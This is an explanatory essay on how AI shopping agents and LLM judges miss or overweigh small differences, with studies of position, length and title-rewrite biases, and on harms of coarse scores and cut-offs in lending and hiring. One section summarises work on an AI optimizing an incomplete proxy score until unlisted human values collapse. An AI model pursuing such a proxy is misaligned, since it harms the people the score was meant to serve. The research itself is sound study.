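Claude Sonnet 4 overlooked a 0.1 rating advantage in more than a quarter of the trials where the listings were otherwise identical, but gave the same advantage as much weight as a large price difference when the products varied. GPT-4.1 also showed both patterns. Missing a small difference and giving it too much weight are separate faults that can occur in the same model.

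A small price cut shows the opposite pattern. For Claude Sonnet 4, a 1% cut adds only 0.016 to U, which would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% to about 10.15%. If the same formula applied to eight otherwise identical listings, the model would choose the discounted one about 13% of the time, but it chose it 99.5% of the time. The model is much like an agent that always chooses A+ over A but is barely more likely to choose A+ over B than to choose A over B.

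That doesn't show that Claude Sonnet 4 finds any products incomparable. The 10.15% is an average over many pages, so a 1% cut might settle the choice on a few pages and do nothing on the rest. Noisy comparison would also produce the pattern. Researchers would need the repeated tests described earlier to tell these explanations apart.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) more directly estimates the monetary value of a seller's cue, such as a badge, by varying price against the cue until an AI shopper is equally likely to choose either product. But an even split doesn't prove that the shopper is indifferent, because an agent with a preferential gap might still not choose reliably after a further small price change.

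### Where the listing stands and how it reads

Position can outweigh a small improvement. According to the fitted model, a product that Claude Sonnet 4 chooses 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favored the left-hand column, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to favor the right. The best slot differs between agents, so a store can't assume that the top left corner is the most valuable.

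Allouah and colleagues told the models to ignore position, but this made little difference. Position still mattered when they replaced the page with a plain text list of products, so the effect doesn't come only from reading a screenshot. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favored the bottom row, but the release favored the top.

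Sellers can also gain sales without improving the product or lowering its price. In one test, GPT-4.1 rewrote the title of one product in each category, using information about the product's features and its competitors' sales, with instructions not to invent features. The new titles raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 points with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Given GPT-4.1's price sensitivity, a product it chose 10% of the time would need a price cut of about 27% to gain 5.6 points.

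The effects varied widely around the averages. The new title had no statistically significant effect in three quarters of the combinations of buyer and category. But one mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its new title placed "large", "non-slip" and "waterproof" nearer the front, even though the old title already included the last two. A landlord who wanted to attract such an agent might do better to rewrite the listing for flat A than to lower the rent.

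### Rating first, then price, then order

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. Their software, ABxLab, alters web pages before an agent sees them. Each agent opened two products from the same category in separate tabs and put the one it judged better in its cart. In the main trials, the products' ratings differed by at most 10 points out of 100 and their prices by at most 50%. In other trials, the products had equal ratings, or equal ratings and equal prices.

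The table shows how many percentage points each advantage added to a product's chance of being chosen. In the two columns for viewing order, a negative figure means the agent tended to choose the product it viewed second. For comparison, 30 people made 50 choices each from the main set.

| Chooser (tested in 2025) | Higher rating | Lower price | Lower price, equal ratings | Viewed first | Viewed first, equal ratings and prices |
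|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 13.4 | −4.1 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 16.7 | −5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.8 | 33.8 | 75.1 | −2.0 | −47.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 20.4 | −9.2 | −23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 2.9 | −0.9 | 1.3 | 88.8 | 92.7 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.4 | not tested | 4.0 | not tested |

For most models, rating had the largest effect, or price if the ratings were equal. When prices were equal too, several models relied heavily on the order in which they had viewed the products. Cherep and colleagues infer that agents apply one criterion after another, much like a lexicographic rule. Under a strict lexicographic rule, price would matter only when ratings tied. Price had some effect in the main trials, but the rules for selecting pairs allowed ties, so some of that effect may have come from tied pairs.

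Not every model shows this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the cheaper product weakened when ratings were equal and was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the product it viewed first, so a better rating or a lower price would not have helped the other product.

A strong response to these cues isn't always a bias, although Cherep and colleagues describe agents as more biased than people because they respond more strongly. An agent that chose at random would score zero in every column, but it would be a poor shopper. A large preference for the cheaper of two equally rated products may be good judgement. Order is different, because it carries no information about the product. The human figures for rating, price and order are also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

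### Missing small advantages and overreacting to larger ones

Cherep and colleagues tested whether agents respond to the size of an advantage by selecting further pairs of products with small, medium and large gaps in price or rating. Agents were more likely to choose the cheaper product, but widening the price gap made little difference once that product was clearly cheaper. Even a gap equal to the full price of the cheaper product had only a modest effect. A one-point change in rating rarely had a significant effect, except in Claude Sonnet 4.

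People's responses to physical stimuli also level off. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) notes that plotting how often people give a response against the strength of a stimulus usually produces an S-shaped curve. The agents' responses in ABxLab looked more like a single step.

A step like this explains how an agent can be both too insensitive and too sensitive. Suppose it ignores rent differences of up to 5% and treats any larger difference as decisive. A landlord who cuts the rent by 4% gains nothing, while one who cuts it by 6% wins the tenant even if a competing flat is in a far better location. Averaged over many cuts, the agent might appear to care about rent exactly as much as the user does, even though it underweights small cuts and overweights large ones.

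The step is correct when the options differ only in rent, as A and A+ do, because the agent should always take the lower rent, whether it saves a dollar or a hundred. When the agent must give up location to save on rent, it should choose the cheaper option more often as the saving grows. The ABxLab products differed in many ways besides price and rating, so a flat response to larger gaps suggests that agents used the sign of the difference and neglected its size.

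Telling the agent what the user wants can make this worse. When Cherep and colleagues added short profiles, such as a statement that the user was on a tight budget or valued highly rated products, the stated preference dominated the choice and largely suppressed the influence of the other attributes. In ACES, a request to prioritize price also made the models more sensitive to it, although some position bias remained. A user who mentions rent so that the agent notices A+ may therefore end up with a cheap flat in a terrible location.

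### Newer models

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The models included GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They also measured sensitivity to price and quality in all the models except GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All ten models measured were less likely to choose the premium product when its price rose and more likely to choose it when its quality improved.

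On average, doubling the premium product's price relative to the standard product's lowered its chance of being chosen by 15 percentage points. Doubling the ratio of their quality scores raised that chance by 44 points. If equal percentage changes in price have equal effects, a 5% discount would raise it by only about 1 point. GPT 5.4 produced the quality scores by rating each description from 0 to 100, so doubling quality isn't directly comparable to doubling price.

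The way a purchase was described often affected the choice more than such a discount could. Sun and colleagues described some purchases as a treat after a small reward and others as ordinary and practical. The models chose the premium product about three and a half times as often when the purchase was described as a treat. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account increased the rate by 36%. These cues had the largest effects when the choice was otherwise close, and neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning reliably reduced them. People also spend more freely on treats, so the models may partly be inferring correctly what the user wants. But the choice between A+ and B is also close, so an agent could easily decide it based on how the user phrased the request.

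Different models can also produce different reactions to the same price change. *MatrAIx* (2026) used three models to simulate 1,000 customers reacting to a new price for the board game Candy Land. With GPT 5.5, 98.3% of the simulated customers hesitated or reacted more negatively, compared with 83.3% with Haiku 4.5 and 27.0% with Opus 4.8. The customer descriptions were the same for all three, so the differences came from the models.

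In a real store, an agent may never see the better offer. In an example from *MemoryArena* (2026), GPT-5-mini bought the first suitable gel moisturizer it found for $19.99, as a satisficing agent would. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash looked at more options and bought one for $13.45. *Shopping Companion* (2026) analyzed GPT-5's failures on a set of shopping tasks and attributed 39.1% of them to guessing a product's features from its title without opening the page. In both cases the agent lacked the information it needed, so ranking products on a finer scale wouldn't have helped.

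### How models settle a choice with no better option

An agent with no preference between A+ and B still has to choose one, and language models don't seem to choose at random. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Qwen 3.5 35B) to choose between pairs of numbers, names and fictional cities. They put each pair in both orders and used 50 wordings of the question.

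All five models chose the larger number between 70% and 79% of the time. Names that start with a vowel beat other names between 60% and 76% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first of two names in 82% of comparisons, whereas Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini did so in 51%. Small changes to the question could strengthen or weaken these tendencies, often for no obvious reason.

An agent that keeps choosing flat B over flat A may be responding to B's street name, which an observer could mistake for a preference for the flat itself. A small improvement to A would then have to outweigh the effect of the name. Researchers can test for this by giving the same flat different street names and seeing whether the choice changes. In shopping, a familiar brand could have the same effect. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, found that Claude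 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 65.1% to 58.7% when all the wrong answers were more famous than the right one.

### One ranking or several?

A model might also switch between rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, to pick the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, the city with more people and the isotope with the longer half-life.

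The study tested for strong stochastic transitivity. This condition requires that if an agent chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, it must choose x over z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The models violated the condition even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the question fixed. Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model that draws one of several rankings at random and compares the options by it. This model often predicted new choices better than a single noisy ranking did.

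Failing the test rules out a single ranking only if the noise is the same for every comparison. The noisy agent from the flats example has one exact ranking, but it also fails, because some comparisons are harder for it than others. It chooses A+ over A every time and A over B half the time, so to pass, it would have to choose A+ over B every time. It does so only 50.6% of the time.

Cycles in a model's choices are stronger evidence. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Harder comparisons can bring the rates closer to 50%, but they don't reverse which option the model usually chooses. A mixture of rankings can produce a cycle, and so can a rule that compares options one attribute at a time.

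The number of rankings needed also varied by task. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the moral dilemmas and both factual tasks but about three for the jokes. Qwen 3.6 35B needed about one for the jokes and three for the moral dilemmas. Several models needed more than one even for half-lives, which have a correct order, so multiple rankings can reflect patchy knowledge as well as competing values. Either way, a user may get an agent that weighs rent differently from one choice to the next.

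### When a model gives the grades

Developers also use language models as judges, to grade or compare other models' answers. If the grading scale is coarse, an answer that is slightly better than another can get the same score.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asked GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same question tied. If it had used 20 scores equally often and at random, only 5% of pairs would have tied, so the scores must also have bunched together. When the task was to pick the best of four answers, at least two shared the top score in 99% of cases, so the choice between them had to depend on something other than the score.

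When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it almost always named a winner, even though it could declare a tie, and the comparisons recovered quality differences that its separate scores had hidden. Those scores often left out information the judge had, just as the agent that calculates 6.1 for A+ reports 6. This loss matters when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because a tie doesn't show which answer the model should imitate.

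Shorter scales have the same problem. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested how often judges scored a better answer strictly higher than a worse one on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 70B did so 50.1% of the time and InternLM2.5 20B only 16.9%. Most scores were near the top of the scale, which left little room to separate good answers from very good ones.

*TrustJudge* (2025) found that language models used as judges sometimes prefer an answer in a direct comparison even though they gave it a lower score when rating the answers separately. Judges also rated x equal to y and y equal to z, but not x equal to z, a pattern that Luce's threshold rule predicts. They sometimes preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, which a single threshold on overall quality can't produce.

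Finer scales aren't always better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found that models agreed most closely with human graders on a scale from 0 to 5. This is plausible if a judge's finer distinctions are mostly noise. But agreement on grades doesn't show that a judge can choose the better of two similar answers, since two graders can agree perfectly by giving both answers a 4.

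Judges may also declare ties because the difference is hard to see. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) asked models which of two passages better answered a search query. Ties became more common as the passages got closer in quality. When the models named a winner, they were right at least 85% of the time, and Qwen reached 93% on one test set. Those figures exclude the tied pairs, which were probably the hardest, so the models might do much worse if they had to choose every time.

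### What decides a close verdict

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reviews research which found that the position of an answer affects a language model's judgment most when the two answers being compared are similar in quality. An answer that is only slightly better is therefore more likely to lose because of its position than one that is much better.

The size of the position bias depends on the judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders so that an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was off by 19.2. Frontier and reasoning models had less bias than small, cheap ones. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which tested judges in several languages, the average judge gave the same verdict on overall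 quality in both orders only 70.3% of the time.

A model's position bias can change direction from one task to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it usually favored the second when comparing summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred the first of two names in the study by Blumer and colleagues, but it had an even stronger preference for the second summary. Among 908 pairs where its verdict changed with the order, it chose the second summary both times in 794 and the first both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed little bias either way. A developer who measures a judge's bias on one task and subtracts it on another could make the verdicts worse.

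Showing each pair in both orders avoids this problem, but it can't recover a quality difference that the judge ignored. If the judge chooses the second answer both times, each answer gets one vote, so the slightly better answer ties when it should win.

Model judges may also use length as a substitute for quality. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tested spoken conversations, they had a length bias of 17.3%, versus 12.9% for people. In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.3-70B favored longer answers more than people did, by 11.3 and 9.9 points, but Qwen2.5-7B favored them slightly less than people did. These comparisons don't show that the models were wrong, because a longer answer may contain more useful detail.

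*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the length while keeping the meaning the same. It tested judges that handle images as well as text, and some strongly preferred the wordier version. Overall, length influenced these judges more than position did. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for length bias, because the longer answer is still longer in either position.

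## What harm follows when coarse scores decide at scale?

A shopping agent that overlooks a lower rent costs one tenant a little money. But when a single score ranks every flat, loan or job application in a market, it can fail to reflect similar improvements thousands of times. People also start to change what they offer to suit the score.

### What the score leaves out

Suppose a city uses software to divide a housing budget of 10 units between lower rents (x) and better locations (y). The true value to tenants is √x + √y, so each extra unit spent on either helps less than the one before. The software maximizes a proxy that counts only √x, so it spends all 10 units on rents, which gives tenants a value of √10, or about 3.16. An even split would have given them 2√5, or about 4.47.

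Raising the proxy can help tenants at first. If the city starts with 1 unit on rents and 9 on locations, the value is 4, and moving money to rents raises it until the split is even. Moving more money after that lowers it. Moving the last tenth of a unit raises the proxy by 0.016 but lowers the value tenants get from location by 0.316, about 20 times as much.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world but gives a robot a score that includes only some of them. The score rises with each attribute it includes, the person's value rises with every attribute, and the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot keeps changing the world to make the score as high as possible. If this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, because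 otherwise the robot could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the score includes.

This doesn't always leave the person worse off than before. If the city had started with 1 unit on each attribute and 8 unspent, the value would have risen from 2 to 3.16.

A second theorem gives the two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete score eventually does unlimited damage. The first is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The second is that, for any level of value, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.

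The square-root example can't show this because y stops at zero. Suppose the value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), and y can be negative, as when the city saves money by building next to a waste dump. An even split is still best, with a value of about −0.01. But if y can fall to −5, the software raises x to 15 and the value drops to about −148. If y can fall to −10, the value drops to about −22,000.

An agent that picks one flat from a fixed list can't make locations worse. But if most tenants used agents that ranked flats by rent alone, developers would profit from building cheap flats in bad places, much as sellers can profit from rewriting listings for AI buyers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content platform that values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. If its ranking maximizes only the first two, total value rises at first and then falls.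 Total value eventually drops below where it started, whichever two attributes the score includes.

One remedy is to forbid the software from changing anything that the score omits. If the city starts with 1 unit on each attribute, the software can spend the 8 spare units on rents and reach √9 + √1 = 4. Every gain in the score is then a real gain. But the software has to protect attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede is difficult.

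Another remedy is to revise the score regularly so that it covers the attributes where extra resources currently help most. The city would reward lower rents until the split was even and then stop. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of revisions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining the remedies leads to the best feasible outcome, assuming diminishing returns among other things. Under the combined remedy, each new score covers the attributes where extra resources help most and least, and the robot leaves the rest alone.

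The reviews help only if someone looks beyond the score. People who can't list everything they value may still recognize a bad location, but an official who checks only average rents will think the software is working well.

### Different people, same score

A score can also do harm by treating different people alike. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) gives an example that can be adapted to a college with 1,000 applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group. Applicants in either group are strong only if they have both good grades and a good essay.

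| Group | Good grades and essay | Good grades only | Good essay only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 360 | 90 | 40 | 10 |
| Disadvantaged | 10 | 40 | 90 | 360 |

To save time, the college ignores essays and picks at random from the 500 applicants with good grades. If it has 100 places, it admits on average 74 strong applicants and 10 from the disadvantaged group. It could instead first admit the 10 disadvantaged applicants with both good grades and good essays, then fill the other 90 places at random from the remaining applicants with good grades. It would then admit about 76 strong applicants and 17 from the disadvantaged group.

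Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple score can be improved in both efficiency and equity. They call a score simple if it uses some features, ignores the rest, and gives all applicants who match on the chosen features the same value, their average quality. They measure efficiency by the average quality of the people admitted and equity by the disadvantaged group's share of places. For any simple score, some other rule does at least as well on both measures for every number of places, and better on both for some number of places. A more general version of the result covers any bands that ignore group membership and contain applicants of different quality.

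The proof assumes that group membership makes no difference to quality once all the features are known. It also assumes that the disadvantaged group becomes scarcer relative to the other group at every step up in quality, and that no two sets of applicants have the same average by coincidence.

A lower average for the disadvantaged group doesn't guarantee that a coarse score can be improved on both measures. In one counterexample, that group averages 0.174 and the other 0.182, but disadvantaged applicants do better than other applicants with the same value of the more important of two features. A score that uses only that feature and group membership can't be improved on both measures.

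The result doesn't show that the most detailed score is the fairest. If the college had 370 places and read every essay, it would admit the 370 strong applicants, only 10 of them disadvantaged. If it chose by grades alone, it would admit 37 disadvantaged applicants on average. The improved rule for 100 places also depends on each applicant's group membership, which the law may forbid the college to use.

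Simplifying the score can also create a reason to discriminate. Suppose a college sees applicants' grades but doesn't read their essays. If 80% of advantaged applicants with good grades are strong, but only 20% of disadvantaged applicants with the same grades are, the college can admit stronger students by ranking the advantaged group first. Group membership would add no information if the college had read the essays.

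Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to Agan and Starr's large field experiment on hiring. After some local governments barred employers from asking about criminal records, racial disparities in callbacks increased. A plausible explanation is that employers who could no longer see the records used race to guess who had a record.

### One point at 620

If a lender sets a cut-off at a credit score of 620, a borrower gains nothing by going from 580 to 600 but gets whatever the cut-off controls by going from 619 to 620. Fennell (2021), in *Sizing Up Categories*, adds that small measurement errors near a sharp boundary can have large consequences, and that people have a reason to manipulate classifications that affect them.

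The FICO score cutoff at 620 is a well-studied case from American home lending. FICO scores summarize a borrower's credit history, and nearly all fall between 500 and 800. In 1995 Freddie Mac, a government-sponsored company that buys home loans from lenders, asked for a basic review of borrowers above 660, a fuller one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620.

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, studied more than a million home loans made between 2001 and 2006 that lenders had sold to be securitized, or bundled together for investors. Among loans that required little documentation, more than twice as many went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 as to borrowers just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often within two years, though they should have been slightly safer. Their default rate was higher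 by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point, compared with an average default rate of 5%.

Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders took less care over loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620 because those loans were easier to sell. On this account, the cut-off affected lenders' effort rather than borrowers'. Borrowers would have found it hard to raise their scores past 620 on purpose, since doing so usually takes three to six months.

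Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute the cause. The main data used by Keys and colleagues contained only securitized loans, so it couldn't show whether lenders sold a larger share of loans above 620. Using data that included unsold loans, Bubb and Kaufman found jumps in the number of loans and in the default rate at both 620 and 660, but no matching jump in the share sold. They think lenders checked less carefully above the line because Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, a similar company, had told them to, and because popular lending software had the cut-offs built in.

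Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed two markets, one for loans sold to Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae and one for loans sold to private buyers. *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, by Bubb and Kaufman, then examined samples that kept the two apart. Lenders' cut-offs persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market had collapsed. This favors Bubb and Kaufman's explanation, although lenders might also have kept the cut-offs out of habit. Both sides agree that lenders checked borrowers just above 620 less carefully than almost identical borrowers just below it.

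### Screening job applicants

Employers often filter résumés with software called applicant tracking systems. *The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) models older systems as rules that advance or reject candidates based on whether their résumés contain specific words, so a candidate who describes the right skill in different words can be rejected. Fofanah (2026), in *Quantifying Algorithmic Friction in Automated Resume Screening Systems*, simulated this kind of screening. Keyword screening rejected many more qualified candidates than a method that compared meanings, and the second method was no less precise.

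The simulations in *The Algorithmic Barrier* are weak evidence about real hiring. The paper acknowledges that the direction of its result was expected, because the data were built to contain differences in wording. The simulations show how a qualified candidate could lose a job for using a synonym, but not how often this happens.

Candidates who know the right words can also add them without becoming better at the job. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) models what an employer should do when AI makes this polishing easy for some applicants. In the model, the employer can see credentials and work history but has to infer other qualities from reports, such as cover letters, which applicants can inflate with some effort.

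Suppose a job is worth 1 to each applicant, and the employer requires a report of 10. Inflating a report to 10 takes effort equal to ((10 − true quality) / polishing skill)², measured in the same units as the job's value. An applicant with a quality of 8 and a polishing skill of 1 would need an effort of 4, which is more than the job is worth, so they don't inflate their report. An applicant with a quality of 4 and a skill of 10 needs only 0.36, so they inflate theirs and get through, even though they are the worse applicant.

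As applicants differ more in how well they can polish reports, the hiring rule that is best for them and the employer together gets closer to using credentials alone. A coarser ranking is then the right response, because the extra information in reports no longer indicates quality. Reports still have some value, however, and Qian and Yu recommend hiring applicants with strong credentials without one and letting some applicants below the usual cut-off qualify with one. An employer that ignores the burden on applicants might instead demand reports from everyone, even when the reports no longer affect who gets hired.

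The model assumes that, among applicants with the same credentials, polishing skill is unrelated to true quality. The assumption may not hold, because Qian and Yu cite evidence that AI helps weaker writers and lower-quality applicants most.

### Why use a cut-off at all?

Cut-offs can save money. Bubb and Kaufman model a lender that pays a fixed cost to investigate a borrower. Suppose the loan is for $100,000, and a $500 investigation catches a quarter of the people who would default. If defaulters repay nothing, investigating someone with a 2% chance of default saves an average of 2% × 25% × $100,000, or $500, which equals the cost of the investigation. The lender should therefore investigate borrowers above 2% and approve safer ones without a check.

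The investigations reduce defaults among borrowers just on the risky side of the line to about 1.5%, while the rate just on the safe side stays at 2%. The same odd pattern appears at 620, and here a sensible rule produces it. The lender could in theory investigate a little less as the risk falls, but many checks, such as an interview, either happen or don't.

Bubb and Kaufman regard the 620 cut-off as a useful but imperfect rule. The best cut-off would differ between borrowers if other facts about them also predicted default.

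A published cut-off is also predictable. Borrowers know what to aim for, and a company that buys loans can check that lenders have followed the rule. A refusal can be easier to challenge too, if the borrower knows the rule and their score. Someone refused at 615 because of a debt they had already repaid can point to the mistake and ask whether correcting it would take them past 620. According to *The Algorithmic Barrier*, candidates rejected by tracking systems get no feedback, so hiring software of this kind doesn't give them the same chance to challenge a decision.

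A cut-off does less harm when it triggers a closer look than when it ends the application, because reviewers can then consider facts the score left out. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, for example, still bought loans to borrowers with credit scores below 620 if other facts made up for the low score.

### Softening the edge

Suppose a score runs from 0 to 100, and the best treatment is worth $1,000 more than the worst. The table compares a cut-off with three alternatives. It assumes that people can inflate their scores, without really improving, for either $200 or $5 a point.

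| Rule | Most that one extra point can earn | Who inflates at $200 a point | Who inflates at $5 a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 50 | $1,000 | People 1 to 4 points short | Everyone below 50 |
| Ten equal bands | $111 | Nobody | Everyone below the top band |
| Continuous score | $10 | Nobody | Everyone below 100 |
| Lottery, with the chance of winning rising steadily between 40 and 60 | $50 on average | Nobody | Everyone below 60 |

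All three alternatives remove the reason to inflate a score when inflating it is hard, but when it is easy, they give a reason to people who would have had none under the cut-off. Only the continuous score rewards every honest improvement.

Fennell argues that broader categories sometimes work better than finer ones because they can combine opposing incentives. An insurance policy that covers a single risk attracts people who know they face it. Adding cover for an opposite risk makes the policy harder to exploit, because people likely to claim for one are unlikely to claim for the other.

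Bands and continuous scores suit benefits that come in degrees, such as a lower interest rate. A job or a research grant usually goes to one applicant or another, so a lottery may be the only way to make the cutoff less abrupt. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the European Research Council, the British Academy and other funders have drawn winners at random from all proposals above a quality threshold, and objects that a proposal can then win over one that is clearly better. Likewise, a flat-hunting agent that drew at random from all acceptable flats could return A when A+ was on the list.

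*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) describes a partial lottery that avoids much of this problem. It selects the strongest candidates outright and draws only among those near the cut-off, giving better odds to those with stronger claims. A weaker candidate near the cut-off can still beat a stronger one, but if the loser dominates the winner, the organizer could swap them.

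Lotteries are most useful when many institutions rely on the same score. If ten lenders all use the same cut-off, an applicant one point below it gets ten refusals. If each lender instead gave that applicant a one-in-three chance in a separate draw, the probability of ten refusals would be under 2%. But a rejected applicant can't tell bad luck from a mistake unless the lender discloses both the score and the odds.

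## Should an AI agent be able to have no preference between options?

A lender can send close cases to a reviewer or a lottery only if its software can identify them. An agent choosing a flat likewise has to detect when the user's values don't settle the choice. Wang argues that the usual designs can't detect such cases because they can't represent two options as incomparable.

### One number or a shortlist

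An agent that adds up weighted scores gives A and B 6 points each and reports a tie. With slightly different weights, it would report that one is better. These are the only two kinds of answer it can give, because two scores are either equal or unequal.

An agent that discards only dominated options keeps both A and B, but it would also keep both for a user who was exactly indifferent between them. In Wang's example, a shopper would be as happy with three apples and four oranges as with one apple and seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, so the agent keeps both, just as it would if the shopper found them incomparable.

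Engineers can calculate how evenly an agent spreads its probability over the available actions, but this doesn't show why the agent is undecided. The spread could be even because the options are equally good, because the agent lacks information, or because the options are incomparable.

Wang concludes that agents designed as optimizers can't identify hard choices. This conclusion is too broad, since his proposed remedy combines several optimizers. But his argument holds for an agent that relies on a single score.

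### Does it matter?

Wang derives three problems for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. One, which he calls the blockage problem, is that there is no correct set of weights to give the agent. A panel of ethicists could agree about which values matter and still accept several ways of weighting efficiency against fairness. An agent built with one of these weightings would treat as settled a choice that the whole panel considered open.

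The untrustworthiness problem is that people might distrust a machine that never finds a choice hard. Wang recalls a student of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. If the student had found this easy, people would have thought something was wrong with him.

The unreliability problem affects agents that learn from people's choices. When a traveler books Lisbon over Barcelona, an agent can't tell from the booking alone whether the traveler preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or started without a preference and formed one by thinking it over.

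Unreliability seems the most serious of these, because it corrupts what the agent learns. Distrust isn't inevitable, because people have long relied on ordinary software that never identifies a choice as hard, as Wang admits. Blockage does less harm in a single choice than it may seem to, because an agent that uses one acceptable weighting always picks a best option under that weighting. The harm builds up when many people use the agent. With a price weight of 0.5, it would send ten thousand undecided tenants to A+ and none to B, and tell each of them that A+ was better.

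Wang thinks an argument about optimizers may not apply to language models. In his view, a model that recommends Lisbon is predicting text in the role of someone who chooses, not weighing Lisbon's prices against Barcelona's architecture. A model can also write that a choice is hard and explain why, but Wang thinks it would only be predicting how people usually respond to such choices. He adds that no study has shown a model distinguishing incomparability from equality or uncertainty, and that a model's choices alone could not clearly show this.

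Whether an AI agent weighs rent against location or only produces text matters less when it can sign a lease, because a tenant in the wrong flat has the same complaint either way. A designer can still ask whether the agent's choices follow one ranking or several, as some models' choices seem to.

### Three models that must agree

Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring models with slightly different weights, and counting it as having a preference only when all the models agree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an ambivalent person to a jury in which each juror holds one permissible ranking. Wang has not tested this proposal.

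For the flats, three models could put weights of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 on price and the rest on location.

| Weight on price | Value of A | Value of A+ | Value of B | A against B | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 5.80 | 5.89 | 6.20 | B | B |
| 0.50 | 6.00 | 6.10 | 6.00 | Equal | A+ |
| 0.55 | 6.20 | 6.31 | 5.80 | A | A+ |

All three models rank A+ above A, so the agent takes the lower rent when nothing else differs. They disagree on whether A or B is better, and still disagree when A+ replaces A, so the agent has no preference in either case. A large enough rent cut would make all three favor A over B. The model with a weight of 0.45 is the last to do so, once A's price score passes 4/0.45, or about 8.9.

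The result depends on requiring the models to agree unanimously. Under a majority vote, A would tie with B and A+ would beat B by two models to one, so the small improvement would determine the choice.

Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, feared that machines would need much more complex data to recognize parity, Chang's fourth relation. Because parity isn't transitive, they thought the training data would have to record it pair by pair. A thousand flats form 499,500 pairs, but Wang's method needs only three values per flat, or 3,000 in all, to compute the relation between any two. This works only if a few sets of weights capture the ways people could reasonably rank the flats.

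The amount of computation needed depends on the form of the models. With two attributes and fixed scores, the agent only needs to run the models at 0.45 and 0.55, because a flat that wins at both weights also wins at every weight between them. This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks that have learned to score options from examples, so the agent has to run each one on each option. Wang expects his method to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

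### Who sets the range?

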